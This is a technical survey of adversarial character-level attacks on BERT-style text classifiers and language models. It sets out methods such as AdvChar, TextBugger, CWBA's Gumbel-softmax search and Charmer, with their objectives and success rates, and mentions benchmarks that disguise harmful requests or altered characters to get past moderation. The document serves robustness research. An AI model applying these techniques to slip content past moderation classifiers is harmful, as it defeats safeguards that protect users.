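WordNet does badly because it offers no candidates for most characters. With all three lists, the attack succeeds almost as often as AdvChar, which can choose from the entire vocabulary. So AdvChar's strangest swaps were mostly unnecessary for fooling the classifier. The adapted HotFlip succeeded in 81.4% of untargeted attacks and 40.4% of targeted ones, and it changed more of the text.

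*SemAttack* also includes a run that uses the whole vocabulary as candidates. The attack figures for this run match AdvChar's to the third decimal, but the paper lists the unattacked classifier's accuracy as 81.8% instead of 91.8%. One of the two accuracies is probably a misprint, so small differences between the papers are hard to trust.

Some of the restricted swaps fit very well. Replacing 什么 ("what") with 甚么, an alternative spelling with the same meaning, changed a title's classification from education to entertainment. Others fit no better than the unrestricted ones. In a title about research on whales that had four legs 40 million years ago, "whales" became "carp". "Carp" is a plausible neighbour of "whale", and the title is still grammatical, but the claim is absurd. Choosing from a list of similar characters keeps the replacement close to the original character, but only loosely constrains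 how well it fits the rest of the sentence.

A swap from the sound-alike list also supports the conjecture about typical characters. In a political title, the attack changed 据称 ("reportedly") to 剧称, which sounds the same but begins with the character for "drama". The classifier then labeled the title as entertainment news.

GPT-2 perplexity was 317 for the restricted attack and 488 for HotFlip, so the lists helped by this measure. Human raters barely saw a difference, giving the two sets of Chinese texts average scores of 3.85 and 3.77 out of 5 for language quality.

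### Later attacks without gradients

Most later attacks on Chinese models don't use gradients, but they still use look-alike and sound-alike replacements. *RoChBert* (2022) adapts two English black-box attacks by giving them up to 40 such candidates for each word. *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) describes each character with an 11-symbol code for its pronunciation, strokes and layout. Its attack splits the text into words, looks for replacements with similar codes, and improves a population of 40 altered texts over up to 30 rounds. The attack is black-box and uses the classifier's output probabilities to guide the search.

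Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely moved from BERT to models that generate text. Zhang Yunting and colleagues (2025) ran nine black-box attack methods against ChatGPT in *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估* (an evaluation of ChatGPT's robustness to Chinese adversarial attacks). *CSSBench* (2026) tests small language models on harmful requests disguised with romanised spellings, homophones, inserted symbols or invisible characters. It uses dictionaries and a rewriting model to produce the disguises.

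*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a moderation benchmark, is the most direct recent test of altered characters. It splits characters into their visible parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or builds them from similar shapes in other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ. Two annotators who saw the altered forms without context identified the original character 99% of the time. Across 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, these changes lowered accuracy by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The models kept only 75.7% of their originally correct decisions, but the overall drop was much smaller because other decisions changed from wrong to right.

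These texts were produced by fixed rules, without a search for the most damaging version, so the 5-point drop isn't comparable with AdvChar's 100% success rate. Altering the words that determine the label, such as an insult or the name of a targeted group, did more damage than altering the words around them, which is relevant to the older conjecture.

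## Character swaps through word pieces in English BERT

English BERT has no gradients for individual letters, but an attacker can work around this in two ways. The simpler method uses the gradient only to find the words that most affect the classifier's output, then misspells them by rule. The other method also uses the gradient to choose the misspelling, replacing a word piece inside the word with another from BERT's vocabulary.

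### Finding the word with the gradient, misspelling it by rule

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, describe an attack of the simpler kind. It computes the derivative of the classifier's confidence in its answer with respect to each word, sorts the words by this value, and works down the list. For each word it prepares up to five changes. For "foolish" they are:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
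| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete an inner letter | folish |
| Exchange two neighbouring inner letters | fooilsh |
| Use a look-alike symbol or an adjacent key | fo0lish |
| Use a word with a similar vector | silly |

The attack runs the classifier on each version and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence the most. It stops when the label changes, and gives up if the sentence's similarity to the original falls to 0.8 or below.

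Li and colleagues tested the white-box version on film reviews with three older kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. It succeeded on 80.2% to 95.2% of the reviews and changed 4% to 10% of the words. Changing a random 10% of the words succeeded on at most 2.7% of the reviews.

Unlike BERT, these classifiers read whole words, so a typo affects them much as deleting the word would. BERT still receives fragments of the misspelled word, which could in principle help it recognise the original.

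Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, used a similar recipe on BERT, although they wanted to imitate accidental typos rather than malicious ones. Their program repeats four steps until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of typos:

1. Split the text into word pieces and compute the gradient of the loss for each piece.
2. Take the piece whose gradient vector is longest and find the word it belongs to.
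3. Make a set of typos for that word, such as missing letters, extra letters, hits on an adjacent key, and common misspellings from a Wikipedia list.
4. Run the classifier on each typo. Stop if the label changes; otherwise keep the best-scoring typo and start again.

The length of the gradient vector measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in a word piece's embedding. It doesn't show which letter to change, so the typo has to come from the keyboard rules.

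The table shows BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, depending on how the program chose the words.

| Typos allowed | Largest gradient | Random word | Smallest gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 56.8% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

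One typo in the most important word lowers accuracy by about 24 points (the paper elsewhere gives 70.3% for this case, which would make the drop 22.6), while a typo in the least important word lowers it by about one. From the seventh typo on, choosing words at random does more damage. Sun and colleagues explain that the words with the largest gradients already contain typos by then, so the program makes no new changes. Accuracy levels off at 53%, which they note is close to what guessing would achieve. Random choice lowers it to 39.3%, so the plateau is a weakness of this search rather than a limit on what an attack can do. They suggest mixing the two ways of choosing words.

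Of the kinds of typo, hitting the wrong key did the most damage and adding a letter did the least, probably because an extra letter can leave most of the pieces as they were. "Robustness" normally splits into *robust* and *##ness*, and "robustnesss" only adds *##s*. But "inspird", a typo for "inspire", splits into *ins*, *##pi* and *##rd*, which carry very little information about the original word.

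On question answering, most of the damage came from having a typo at all, though using the gradient to choose the word made it worse. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 80.4% of clean questions. With one typo in the question, this fell to 23.6% when the program chose the word with the largest gradient, 35.6% when it chose a word at random, and 41.8% when it chose the word with the smallest gradient.

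In *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022) ranked words by attention scores rather than by gradients. Attention scores are the weights that set how much BERT's positions draw on one another. They then applied typing errors such as "moserator" for "moderator". Their attack succeeded on 73.1% of the texts in one collection and 93.5% in another. The classifier for the second collection labelled only 69% of texts correctly before the attack, so it may have been easy to fool.

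Researchers have also applied this method to newer models. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families a definition and asks for the word. It uses gradients from a small model with the same tokenizer to find the most important tokens in the definition, then inserts a random letter or digit into each, so "a young swan" becomes "a youneg s5wan".

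### Replacing a fragment instead of a letter

Liu and colleagues' character-level white-box attack (CWBA) uses the gradient to choose the new letters as well. The continuation pieces in BERT's vocabulary have embeddings, so the attack can use the gradient to rank them. Swapping one piece for another that differs by a single letter changes that letter in the text. The attack can also insert letters, delete them or swap neighbouring ones in the same way, as long as the vocabulary contains a suitable piece.

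One example is the AG News business story in which "economy" became "econ0my". Liu and colleagues print only the original and final text, so the word's split into pieces and all its numbers below are invented.

The attack first ranks words by the length of their gradient vectors, much as Adv-BERT does, but it uses the gradient of the margin loss. When a word has several pieces, the attack averages their gradient lengths. If "economy" scores 0.9, "profits" 0.6 and "managers" 0.4, "economy" is the first target.

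BERT's own tokenizer probably keeps a common word like "economy" whole, which leaves no fragment to replace. CWBA therefore splits each target word itself:

1. Find the longest vocabulary entry in the first half of the word. This is the start piece.
2. Find the longest continuation piece in the second half. This is the end piece.
3. Let BERT's tokenizer split whatever is left. This gives one or more middle pieces.

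The word "economy" might be split into *econ*, *##o* and *##my*. The attack replaces only the middle piece. Liu and colleagues make the outer pieces as long as possible so that they are less likely to merge with the new letters when the tokenizer splits the finished text. The vocabulary contains few long strings, so adding a letter to a long piece seldom produces another entry.

### Gumbel-softmax

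The attack must now replace *##o* with one of roughly 30,000 entries. HotFlip would estimate the effect of each one from a single gradient. CWBA instead adjusts the choice gradually over hundreds of steps, which requires vectors that lie between those of different pieces. It gets them from Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) developed in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for training networks that make discrete choices.

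Every entry *j* in the vocabulary gets an adjustable score φ(*j*). The technique adds a random number *g*(*j*) to each score, divides by a constant *T*, the temperature, and applies softmax:

π(*j*) = exp((φ(*j*) + *g*(*j*)) / *T*) / Σ exp((φ(*v*) + *g*(*v*)) / *T*)

The sum runs over all entries *v*. The results serve as shares in a mixture of embeddings, which the network receives as input:

*e*(π) = Σ π(*j*) *e*(*j*)

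No text corresponds to a mixture of 81% *##0* and 12% *##a*, but the network can process the mixture's embedding like any other. A small change in a score slightly changes the mixture and therefore the loss, so every score has a gradient. Here is the calculation for three candidates at a temperature of 1, early and late in the search.

| Piece | Early score | Noise | Share | Late score | Noise | Share |
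| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ##o | 3.0 | 0.2 | 91% | 0.5 | −0.1 | 7% |
| ##0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6% | 2.6 | 0.3 | 81% |
| ##a | 0.0 | −0.3 | 3% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12% |

The noise makes the mixture behave like a random draw. Jang and colleagues generate it by drawing a number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log *u*). The probability that a piece has the highest total after this noise is added is exactly its softmax probability without the noise, at a temperature of 1. The top candidate therefore varies during the search, but it is most often one with a high score.

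Liu and colleagues write that they draw the noise itself uniformly between 0 and 1. If so, a piece whose score is more than 1 above all the others would always be chosen, and the choices would no longer follow the softmax probabilities. They may have left the logarithms out of their description.

CWBA's description of the starting scores can't be quite literal either. In that description, the original piece starts at 1 and all other entries at 0. At a temperature of 1 and without noise, the original piece would then make up only about 0.009% of the mixture in a vocabulary of 30,000. Guo and colleagues, whose word-level attack uses the same technique, start the original token at 12 or 15, which gives it a share of about 84% or 99%. CWBA's program presumably does something similar.

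The temperature controls how evenly the mixture spreads its weight across word pieces. When it is close to zero, one piece gets nearly all the weight, so the mixture resembles real text, but the gradients vary a lot from one draw to the next. Higher temperatures make the gradients steadier but the mixture less like any actual piece. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and gradually lower it, while Liu and colleagues keep it at 1.

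### What the search minimises

A mixture can fool the classifier even if none of the pieces in it would do so alone. CWBA therefore computes the margin loss twice:

ℓ_adv = ℓ(*e*(π), *y*) + λ_adv ℓ(*e*(π̂), *y*)

Here *y* is the correct label and π̂ is a one-hot vector for the piece with the largest share. The first term lets the search explore many pieces at once, and the second checks the piece that would go into the text.

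The second term needs a workaround because taking the largest share is a hard choice with no useful gradient. The formula for π̂ divides the largest share by its own absolute value, which always gives 1. Differentiating this ratio as written gives zero, but a program can treat the denominator as a constant and let the gradient pass through the numerator. Jang and colleagues describe a similar trick that uses the discrete choice in the forward pass and the smooth mixture in the backward pass.

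Two more terms keep the new piece close to the old one. For the visual term, Liu and colleagues draw every piece in the Helvetica typeface and pass the picture through ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to get a vector *v*(*j*). The length term uses the number of characters *l*(*j*). Both take the average over the mixture and compare it with the original piece *x*:

ℓ_vis = Σ ‖Σ π(*j*) *v*(*j*) − *v*(*x*)‖

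ℓ_len = Σ |Σ π(*j*) *l*(*j*) − *l*(*x*)|

The outer sums run over all the pieces that the attack may replace. The full objective is

*L* = ℓ_adv + λ_vis ℓ_vis + λ_len ℓ_len

with λ_adv = 1, λ_vis = 0.1 and λ_len = 2. The next table applies it to four possible middle pieces, each with a share of 100%. Suppose the label "business" initially leads by 6 points. With κ = 7, the margin loss is then 13, and counting it twice gives 26.

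| Middle piece | Word | ℓ_adv | 0.1 × ℓ_vis | 2 × ℓ_len | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ##o | economy | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| ##ist | econistmy | 0 | 2.0 | 4 | 6.0 |
| ##a | econamy | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| ##0 | econ0my | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three replacements fool the classifier in this example, and *##0* is the best choice because it looks most like *##o*. In practice, the search can't compare finished words this way. Instead, it uses Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, to adjust the scores of all the middle pieces at once over 300 steps.

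CWBA then draws a piece from the final distribution, joins the parts into "econ0my", and runs the classifier on the resulting text. The attack succeeds if the label is now wrong. Otherwise, CWBA starts again with one more word from the list. For whole texts, it begins with two words and goes up to 15.

The published pseudocode reverses one of these checks. It treats a loss below κ as a failure and moves on to more words, but the margin loss falls below κ exactly when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one, which is the attacker's goal.

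### How well the attack works

Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of four collections. For comparison, they ran DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that finds important words by querying the classifier and then makes random typos in them.

| Collection | BERT's accuracy | After CWBA | Edit distance | After DeepWordBug | Edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 95.1% | 3.2% | 17.3 | 23.7% | 23.4 |
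| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.0% | 18.5 | 27.7% | 19.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.0% | 5.4% | 23.4 | 28.4% | 24.5 |
| DBPedia articles | 99.2% | 6.9% | 19.1 | 19.4% | 34.5 |

On AG News, this is a success rate of about 97%. But the texts change more than "econ0my" might suggest. The paper's Yelp example changes one letter in each of four words, while the average Yelp review needed 18.5 edits.

The attack also works on three other models descended from or related to BERT. They mark their pieces differently (RoBERTa, for example, marks the piece that starts a word, not the ones that continue it), but all of them split words into fragments. For the two tasks in which the model labels individual words, the table gives F1 scores. In ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, the model picks out details such as a destination, and in OntoNotes it recognises names and other entities.

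| Model | AG News | Yelp | ATIS | OntoNotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 95.1 → 3.2 | 97.3 → 4.0 | 96.7 → 9.3 | 87.6 → 5.8 |
| ALBERT | 93.8 → 2.8 | 96.9 → 3.7 | 96.3 → 2.2 | 87.3 → 0 |
| XLNet | 94.6 → 4.6 | 96.5 → 5.5 | 96.2 → 16.6 | 87.6 → 7.1 |
| RoBERTa | 94.7 → 7.5 | 97.2 → 8.4 | 96.6 → 13.0 | 87.7 → 17.0 |

ALBERT is the weakest of the four on every task. RoBERTa holds up best on three of them, but it is still not robust, dropping from 94.7% to 7.5%.

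Attacking entity recognition takes far fewer edits than attacking text classification, because the attacker can misspell the word being labelled. In one OntoNotes sentence, replacing "French" with "Fr€nch" changed the word's predicted label from nationality to organisation. Against BERT, the attack changed the predictions for 96.2% of the entities in OntoNotes, with an average of 2.1 edits. On CoNLL-2003, another entity recognition dataset, it changed 87.5% with an average of 2.9 edits. BERT's F1 score on CoNLL-2003 fell from 93.2 to 14.4 in one table of the paper and to 9.1 in another.

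Training on altered texts only partly helps. After Liu and colleagues added such texts to BERT's training data, its accuracy under attack on AG News rose from 3.2% to 60.3%, and the average edit distance rose from 17.3 to 31.2.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) later tested CWBA on AG News in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* and got lower success rates of 86.7% on BERT and 81.4% on RoBERTa. The drop was larger for Guo and colleagues' attack, which succeeded on only 42.1% of texts against BERT, compared with about 97% in its own paper. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues were promoting their own attack, so they may have tuned the older ones less carefully.

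Liu and colleagues report that CWBA uses an average of 6.1 queries per text on AG News, but that figure can't include the optimisation, which takes up to 300 steps for each number of words it tries. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' test gives a better idea of the computation required, with CWBA taking 174 seconds per text on BERT. Their own attack, Charmer, took 9 seconds and succeeded on 98.5% of the texts with an average of 3.7 edits, compared with CWBA's 15.7. Charmer is a black-box attack. It puts a space at each position to find the most sensitive ones, then tries every character there and keeps the one with the highest loss. On this evidence, an attacker doesn't need gradients to misspell words effectively, even when they are available.

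Gumbel-softmax attacks are still used as baselines. *SPARTA* (2025) adapts Guo and colleagues' version to models that mark the part of an image a text refers to. Finding good settings took about 31 hours on 24 data-centre GPUs.

### What the word ranking adds

To see how much the gradient ranking contributes, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words and left the rest of CWBA unchanged. On AG News, accuracy after the attack was then 54.2% instead of 3.2%, even though the average edit distance rose to 26.7. On CoNLL-2003, the F1 score was 59.4 instead of 9.1.

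The CoNLL-2003 result is partly expected, because the attack changes only one or two words and a random word often isn't part of an entity. Many of the random attempts therefore had little chance of succeeding. AG News is the fairer test, and the ranking also accounts for most of the difference there.

Liu and colleagues didn't run the opposite control, in which they would keep the ranking but replace the middle pieces at random. That would have measured how much using the gradient to choose the misspelling adds. DeepWordBug gives a rough idea, because it chooses words sensibly but makes random typos. It lowered accuracy on AG News to 23.7%, much further than CWBA did with random words. The two programs differ in other ways, but this suggests that choosing the right word matters more than choosing the right letters.

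### When the tokenizer reads the text again

CWBA searches over word pieces, but it outputs ordinary text, which the tokenizer has to split again before the classifier can process it. The new split may differ from the one in the search. Liu and colleagues give the example of *bo*, *##sl* and *##on*, which together spell "boslon". The tokenizer splits this into *bos* and *##lon* because it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word. The network then receives two embeddings that were not part of the optimisation.

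This happened to 31.2% of the words. Guo and colleagues report a similar mismatch for only about 2% of tokens. Their attack replaces tokens in normally tokenized text, whereas CWBA starts from a split that the tokenizer would not have produced.

Yet only about 3% of attacks failed because of the mismatch. Liu and colleagues attribute 35% of failures to it and the other 65% to searches that never found a good solution. That would put the overall failure rate at about 9%, which roughly fits the average over their eight collections.

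They don't explain why so many different splits still work. One likely reason is that the classifier loses the embedding of the original word however the misspelling is split, so "boslon" no longer helps it identify a story about Boston, whether the word becomes two pieces or three. That would also fit the results of Adv-BERT, where keyboard typos did a lot of damage without any control over the resulting pieces. If this is right, the careful search for a middle piece matters less than the method suggests, and much of the effect comes from breaking up an important word.

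Separating the two effects would require texts with the same spelling but different token splits. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for current language models, changing how the prompt splits into tokens in some runs and adding keyboard typos to randomly chosen tokens in others. It doesn't search for the most damaging version of either change, so the comparison concerns ordinary robustness rather than attacks.

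The vocabulary also limits which misspellings CWBA can produce. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many character combinations aren't in it as pieces, so the attack can't use them as replacements.

### Was CWBA the first attack of its kind?

AdvChar, the gradient-based attack on Chinese BERT by Wang, Pan and colleagues, dates from April 2020, two and a half years before CWBA. Liu and colleagues call CWBA the first character-level white-box attack on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but that claim is wrong as stated.

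Two other papers also preceded CWBA. Adv-BERT, from March 2020, needs BERT's gradients to place its typos, although Sun and colleagues presented it as a study of natural errors. Khan and colleagues published an attack they describe as white-box and character-level in February 2022, eight months before CWBA. Liu and colleagues cite none of the three earlier papers.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues class CWBA as a token-based attack with a limit on edit distance, rather than a character-level attack, because it chooses among word pieces and never evaluates individual letters. They suspect that evaluating letters through tokens gives worse results.

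It is easier to defend the narrower claim that CWBA is the first of the four attacks in which the gradient chooses new letters inside a word that BERT would normally read as a whole. In Adv-BERT and in Khan and colleagues' attack, a typing rule produces the new letters, and AdvChar works on a language whose characters are already tokens.

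## Why the chosen swaps do not fit their context

CWBA writes "econ0my" into an English news story, and AdvChar puts a shop owner called Yu into a Chinese headline that mentions no such person. One explanation covers both. It has five premises, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others:

1. The attack's objective has no term for how well the text reads. The published formulas show this, and an experiment with CWBA supports it.
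2. Almost every one-letter replacement in an English word produces a string that isn't a word. Counts of English words show this.
3. The gradient's estimate of a swap's effect leaves out whether the new symbol suits the sentence. This follows from the formula.
4. One changed letter can replace a whole word with unrelated word pieces. The tokenizer's output shows this, but it is an inference that attacks favour such swaps.
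5. The attack damages the words that carry the label, where readers are most likely to notice. Experiments partly support the claim about which words it damages, while the claim about readers is an inference.

### No term for fluency

HotFlip picks the swap it estimates will raise the classifier's loss the most. That loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so a misspelling and a well-chosen synonym get the same score if they lower this probability equally. AdvChar adds a term for the size of the shift in the embeddings, and CWBA adds terms for the look and length of the replacement. These terms compare the replacement with the original, not with the surrounding words.

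A fine-tuned BERT classifier can't supply the missing measure either, so an attacker who wants fluent text has to bring in a second model.

Liu and colleagues removed CWBA's visual and length terms to see what they contribute. The table shows BERT's accuracy on AG News and its F1 score on CoNLL-2003 after each version of the attack.

| Version of CWBA | AG News | Edit distance | CoNLL-2003 | Edit distance |
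| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 3.2% | 17.3 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| Without the visual term | 2.7% | 25.6 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Without the length term | 3.0% | 26.7 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Without either | 2.4% | 37.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

Removing both terms lowers accuracy on AG News by only 0.8 points but more than doubles the edit distance. The attack then makes about 20 additional edits per text that hardly help it fool the classifier. The remaining objective does not penalize those edits, so the search does not avoid them.

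This experiment measures how much the text changes, not how well it reads, and a news item with 17 edits may already read badly. It shows that the attack stays close to the original only when the objective penalizes moving away from it. Similarly, the attack probably preserves fluency only when the objective penalizes losing it.

Such a penalty can also weaken the attack. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight of the visual term, the edit distance fell but more texts kept their correct label. Raising the weight of the length term shortened the edits while barely reducing the attack's success. They suggest that BERT and its relatives may be somewhat robust to look-alike changes, which would explain the difference.

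### Counting a word's neighbours

A word of *L* letters has 25 × *L* one-letter replacements, so "mood" has 100 and "economy" has 175. Psychologists call the real words among them orthographic neighbours and count them because they affect how people process a word.

Merriam-Webster's *Word Finder* lists six words that differ from "mood" only in the first letter: food, good, hood, pood, rood and wood. Changing the last letter gives moon, moos and moot, which Merriam-Webster also lists, as well as moor. Changing the third gives mold. In total, 11 of the 100 candidates are words. No single-letter swap seems to turn "economy" into another word.

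| Word | One-letter replacements | Real words | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 75 | At least 18 | 24% |
| mood | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| Average five-letter word | 125 | 4.9 | 3.9% |
| economy | 175 | 0 | 0% |

The neighbours of "cat" come from *The Tool for Automatic Analysis of Decoding Ambiguity (TAADA)*, which describes software for studying how hard words are to read. The five-letter average comes from NetworkX's *Words/Ladder Graph* example, which uses a list of 5,757 words. The list contains 14,135 pairs that differ in one letter, and each pair gives two words a neighbour, so the average is 4.9 neighbours per word.

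For English as a whole, *CLEARPOND* (Marian, Bartolotti and colleagues, 2012) counted the neighbours of 27,751 words that appear in film and television subtitles at least once per three million words or so. The average word has 7.26 letters, and therefore about 182 possible one-letter replacements, but only 2.83 neighbours. That count also includes words formed by adding or dropping a letter, so at most 1.6% of the replacements are real words. More than a third of the words have no neighbours. A larger dictionary would add some, but mostly rare words like "pood", a Russian unit of weight.

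Attacks often use more than 26 symbols, which makes a swap even less likely to fit its context. With a 96-symbol alphabet, "mood" has 380 replacements, and most of the additional ones put a capital, digit or punctuation mark inside the word.

If an attack's score is unrelated to spelling, the attack will pick a real word about as often as a random draw would. If a share *f* of the candidates are real words and the attack changes *k* words, the chance that all of them are still real words is *f*^*k*. With *f* at 1.6%, an attack that changes two words would leave both as real words in about one of every 4,000 texts. Even those words might not make sense in the sentence.

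### Why HotFlip rules out real words

In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately gave up fluency to preserve meaning. They accepted a character change only if the new string was not in the vocabulary, because a change that produces another word is more likely to alter the meaning. If "good" becomes "goud", a reader can restore it, but if it becomes "food", the reader may read "food" as the intended word, and the original label may no longer apply.

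The ban depends on the vocabulary rather than a full dictionary, which may be why the paper's examples of altered words include "ships" turned into "hips".

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) still uses the ban when training CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to withstand altered text. The ban comes from an earlier study of image generators, in which changing one character could turn a word into another word and lead the generator to draw a different object. The generator drew what the altered text described, so these cases were not errors.

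In their tests, CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 74.7% before the text training to 65.5% when the training texts could contain new English words. The final model, trained with the ban on such words, scored 72.6%. A likely reason for the larger drop is that training on unrestricted swaps teaches the model to treat "cat" and "bat" as the same word, which makes it worse at telling the animals apart.

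CWBA has no such ban, and it sometimes produces a real word. In a review by a Pittsburgh Steelers fan, it changed "rock" to "robk", "rings" to "riigs", "baby" to "bacy" and "stating" to "staging". The last swap produces "just staging what all steeler fans know", where "staging" would pass a basic spell-checker but does not fit the sentence.

### What the gradient leaves out

HotFlip's linear estimate can be well off because replacing a symbol is a large jump in embedding space. Correcting this error would make the swaps more damaging to the classifier but no more fluent, so the error doesn't explain why they read oddly.

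Attacks that measure the loss directly, without a straight-line estimate, also don't check whether the result suits the sentence. Charmer chooses characters by running the classifier on finished texts, and it still produces misspellings. LEAF, a 2025 attack on CLIP, is a faster variant of Charmer that tests at most 50 random positions and then at most 50 random characters.

The gradient depends partly on context because the classifier takes the whole sentence as input, so the best replacement for a letter in "mood" can differ between sentences. But the gradient reflects only how the context affects the label. The phrase "in a … of optimism" needs a noun such as "mood" or "spirit". A swap that breaks this pattern changes the score only if it also affects the classifier's assessment of the topic.

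Limiting the distance between embeddings doesn't solve the problem, as Ebrahimi and colleagues found when they adapted HotFlip to a film-review classifier that reads whole words. They allowed a replacement only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and the two embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded very common words, such as "the", and other forms of the original word.

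Some of the swaps fit well. In a review that calls *Enigma* a good name for such an obscure film, the attack changed "good" to "terrific". In another, it changed "culkin exudes none of the charm" to "culkin infuses none of the charm". Both words are verbs with similar embeddings, but a person doesn't infuse charm in the sense of showing it. The restrictions compare each new word with the old one, so they can't detect whether it fits the sentence. They also ruled out most attacks, leaving only 41 successful examples with one or two changed words. These made up 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

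### How a misspelling changes the pieces

English BERT splits "bosfon" into three fragments instead of keeping it as one word. A swap that produces another common word still gives a single embedding, but for a different word.

If attacks on BERT work mainly by breaking up important words, as CWBA's results suggest, then the misspelling itself makes the attack succeed. Swaps that produce non-words would score higher on average than those that produce real words. The calculation above, which treats the attack's choice as a random draw, would then be too generous.

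That is an inference. A direct test would compare real-word and non-word swaps in the same words, but Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded most real words, and Liu and colleagues don't report one.

Some misspellings stay close to the original word's meaning, even in a model that takes characters as input. Ebrahimi and colleagues list the words whose vectors are closest to some altered words in their news classifier. "Alps" with its first letter changed to "l" ends up near "lips", "laps" and "legs", and "yoTu" ends up near "Tutu" and "Hutu". But "actr", from "actor", stays close to "act", "acting" and "actress". An attack that searches for the highest loss should tend to choose edits like the first two, since "actr" is still useful to the classifier.

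### Damage to the words that matter

CWBA ranks words by their gradients before it changes any letters, and the attack is far weaker when it chooses words at random. The examples suggest that the ranking often picks words a person would also use to choose the label. "Economy" marks a story as business news, and "rock" expresses much of the praise in the Steelers review. In entity recognition, the attack can change the name that the model has to label.

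The pattern is looser in other cases. "Baby" and "stating" are weak signs of whether a review is positive. HotFlip chooses the best swap in the whole text without ranking words first. In one political story it changed "opposition" to "oBposition", which fits the pattern, and the predicted label went from world news to business. In the story about Soweto it changed "mood", which has little to do with the topic.

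Readers probably notice damage to important words more, because they need those words to understand what the text is about. Researchers could test this by putting the same kinds of typo in important and unimportant words and asking people to find them.

The choice of word also affects whether a swap can produce another real word. Changing one character can turn short function words such as "on" and "an" into many other words, but longer content words such as "economy" into few or none. If the ranking favours content words, hardly any of the swaps available to the attack will produce real words.

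### When the spelling is correct

Without the ban, HotFlip could change "mood" to "moon", so that Soweto marked its hundredth birthday "in a moon of optimism". A spell-checker would accept "moon", and BERT would probably read it as a single piece. The premises about non-words and split words therefore don't apply, but the swap still clearly doesn't fit. The other ten neighbours, which include "wood", "moor" and "hood", don't fit either, so lifting the ban would add 11 candidates but no good ones.

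AdvChar's "owner Yu" is a harder case because it is a normal phrase that is wrong only for this story. A better language model might not assign it a low probability, since a phrase can be fluent without fitting its context.

In both cases, few of the candidates available to the attack suit the sentence, and its objective doesn't favour those few. That is enough to explain the poor fit, without considering spelling. The results look so much worse in English because neighbours are scarce and words are split into pieces.

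A swap can still fit its context. Changing "organise" to "organize" or "grey" to "gray" replaces one letter and suits almost any sentence. An attack that allows real words would choose such a swap if it raised the loss most, but few words have a variant spelling that differs by one letter.

### The same problem with whole tokens

Gradient searches that replace tokens instead of individual letters also produce gibberish. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to look for nonsensical openings that make a language model assign a given continuation a higher probability than the real opening does. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a later method related to HotFlip, uses gradients to propose replacement tokens and then tests a batch of them on the model.

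In one example, the original text begins "After the introduction of the Majors, The" and continues "British Army was divided". The model's loss on the continuation was 11.2. The search lowered it to 7.2 by replacing the opening with "REQU Apart British received reformsMilitaryestic Division The". The new opening contains several words related to an army but isn't a sentence.

In a separate test, Gabrielli and colleagues attacked small models that they had trained on simple stories, and measured the perplexity of the openings with an independent model, Llama-3.2-1B. The original openings had a perplexity of about 44. Replacements that succeeded against the normally trained model had a perplexity of 17,344, and those that succeeded against versions trained to be more robust had perplexities between about 8,300 and 12,300.

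These searches start from random tokens, so the text is gibberish from the beginning. The result shows only that lowering the loss doesn't make a text fluent. Word-level attacks that start from ordinary sentences are a better test of whether the search would ruin a fluent text.

### Adding fluency to the objective

An obvious objection is that the attacker could simply add fluency to the objective. Guo and colleagues did this in their word-level attack, GBDA, which stands for Gradient-based Distributional Attack. Like CWBA, it uses Gumbel-softmax to search over mixtures of tokens. Its objective has three parts:

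*L* = margin loss + λ_lm · NLL + λ_sim · (1 − BERTScore)

The margin loss is the one that CWBA uses. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the sum from the perplexity formula without the division by the text's length:

NLL = −Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a more fluent text. For a mixture of tokens, the attack averages −log *p* over the tokens, weighted by their shares. The fluency term therefore changes smoothly with the shares, so the attack can compute its gradient.

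The language model has to use the same tokens as the classifier because it receives the same mixtures. For the attacks on BERT, Guo and colleagues therefore trained a language model with BERT's tokenizer on Wikipedia articles.

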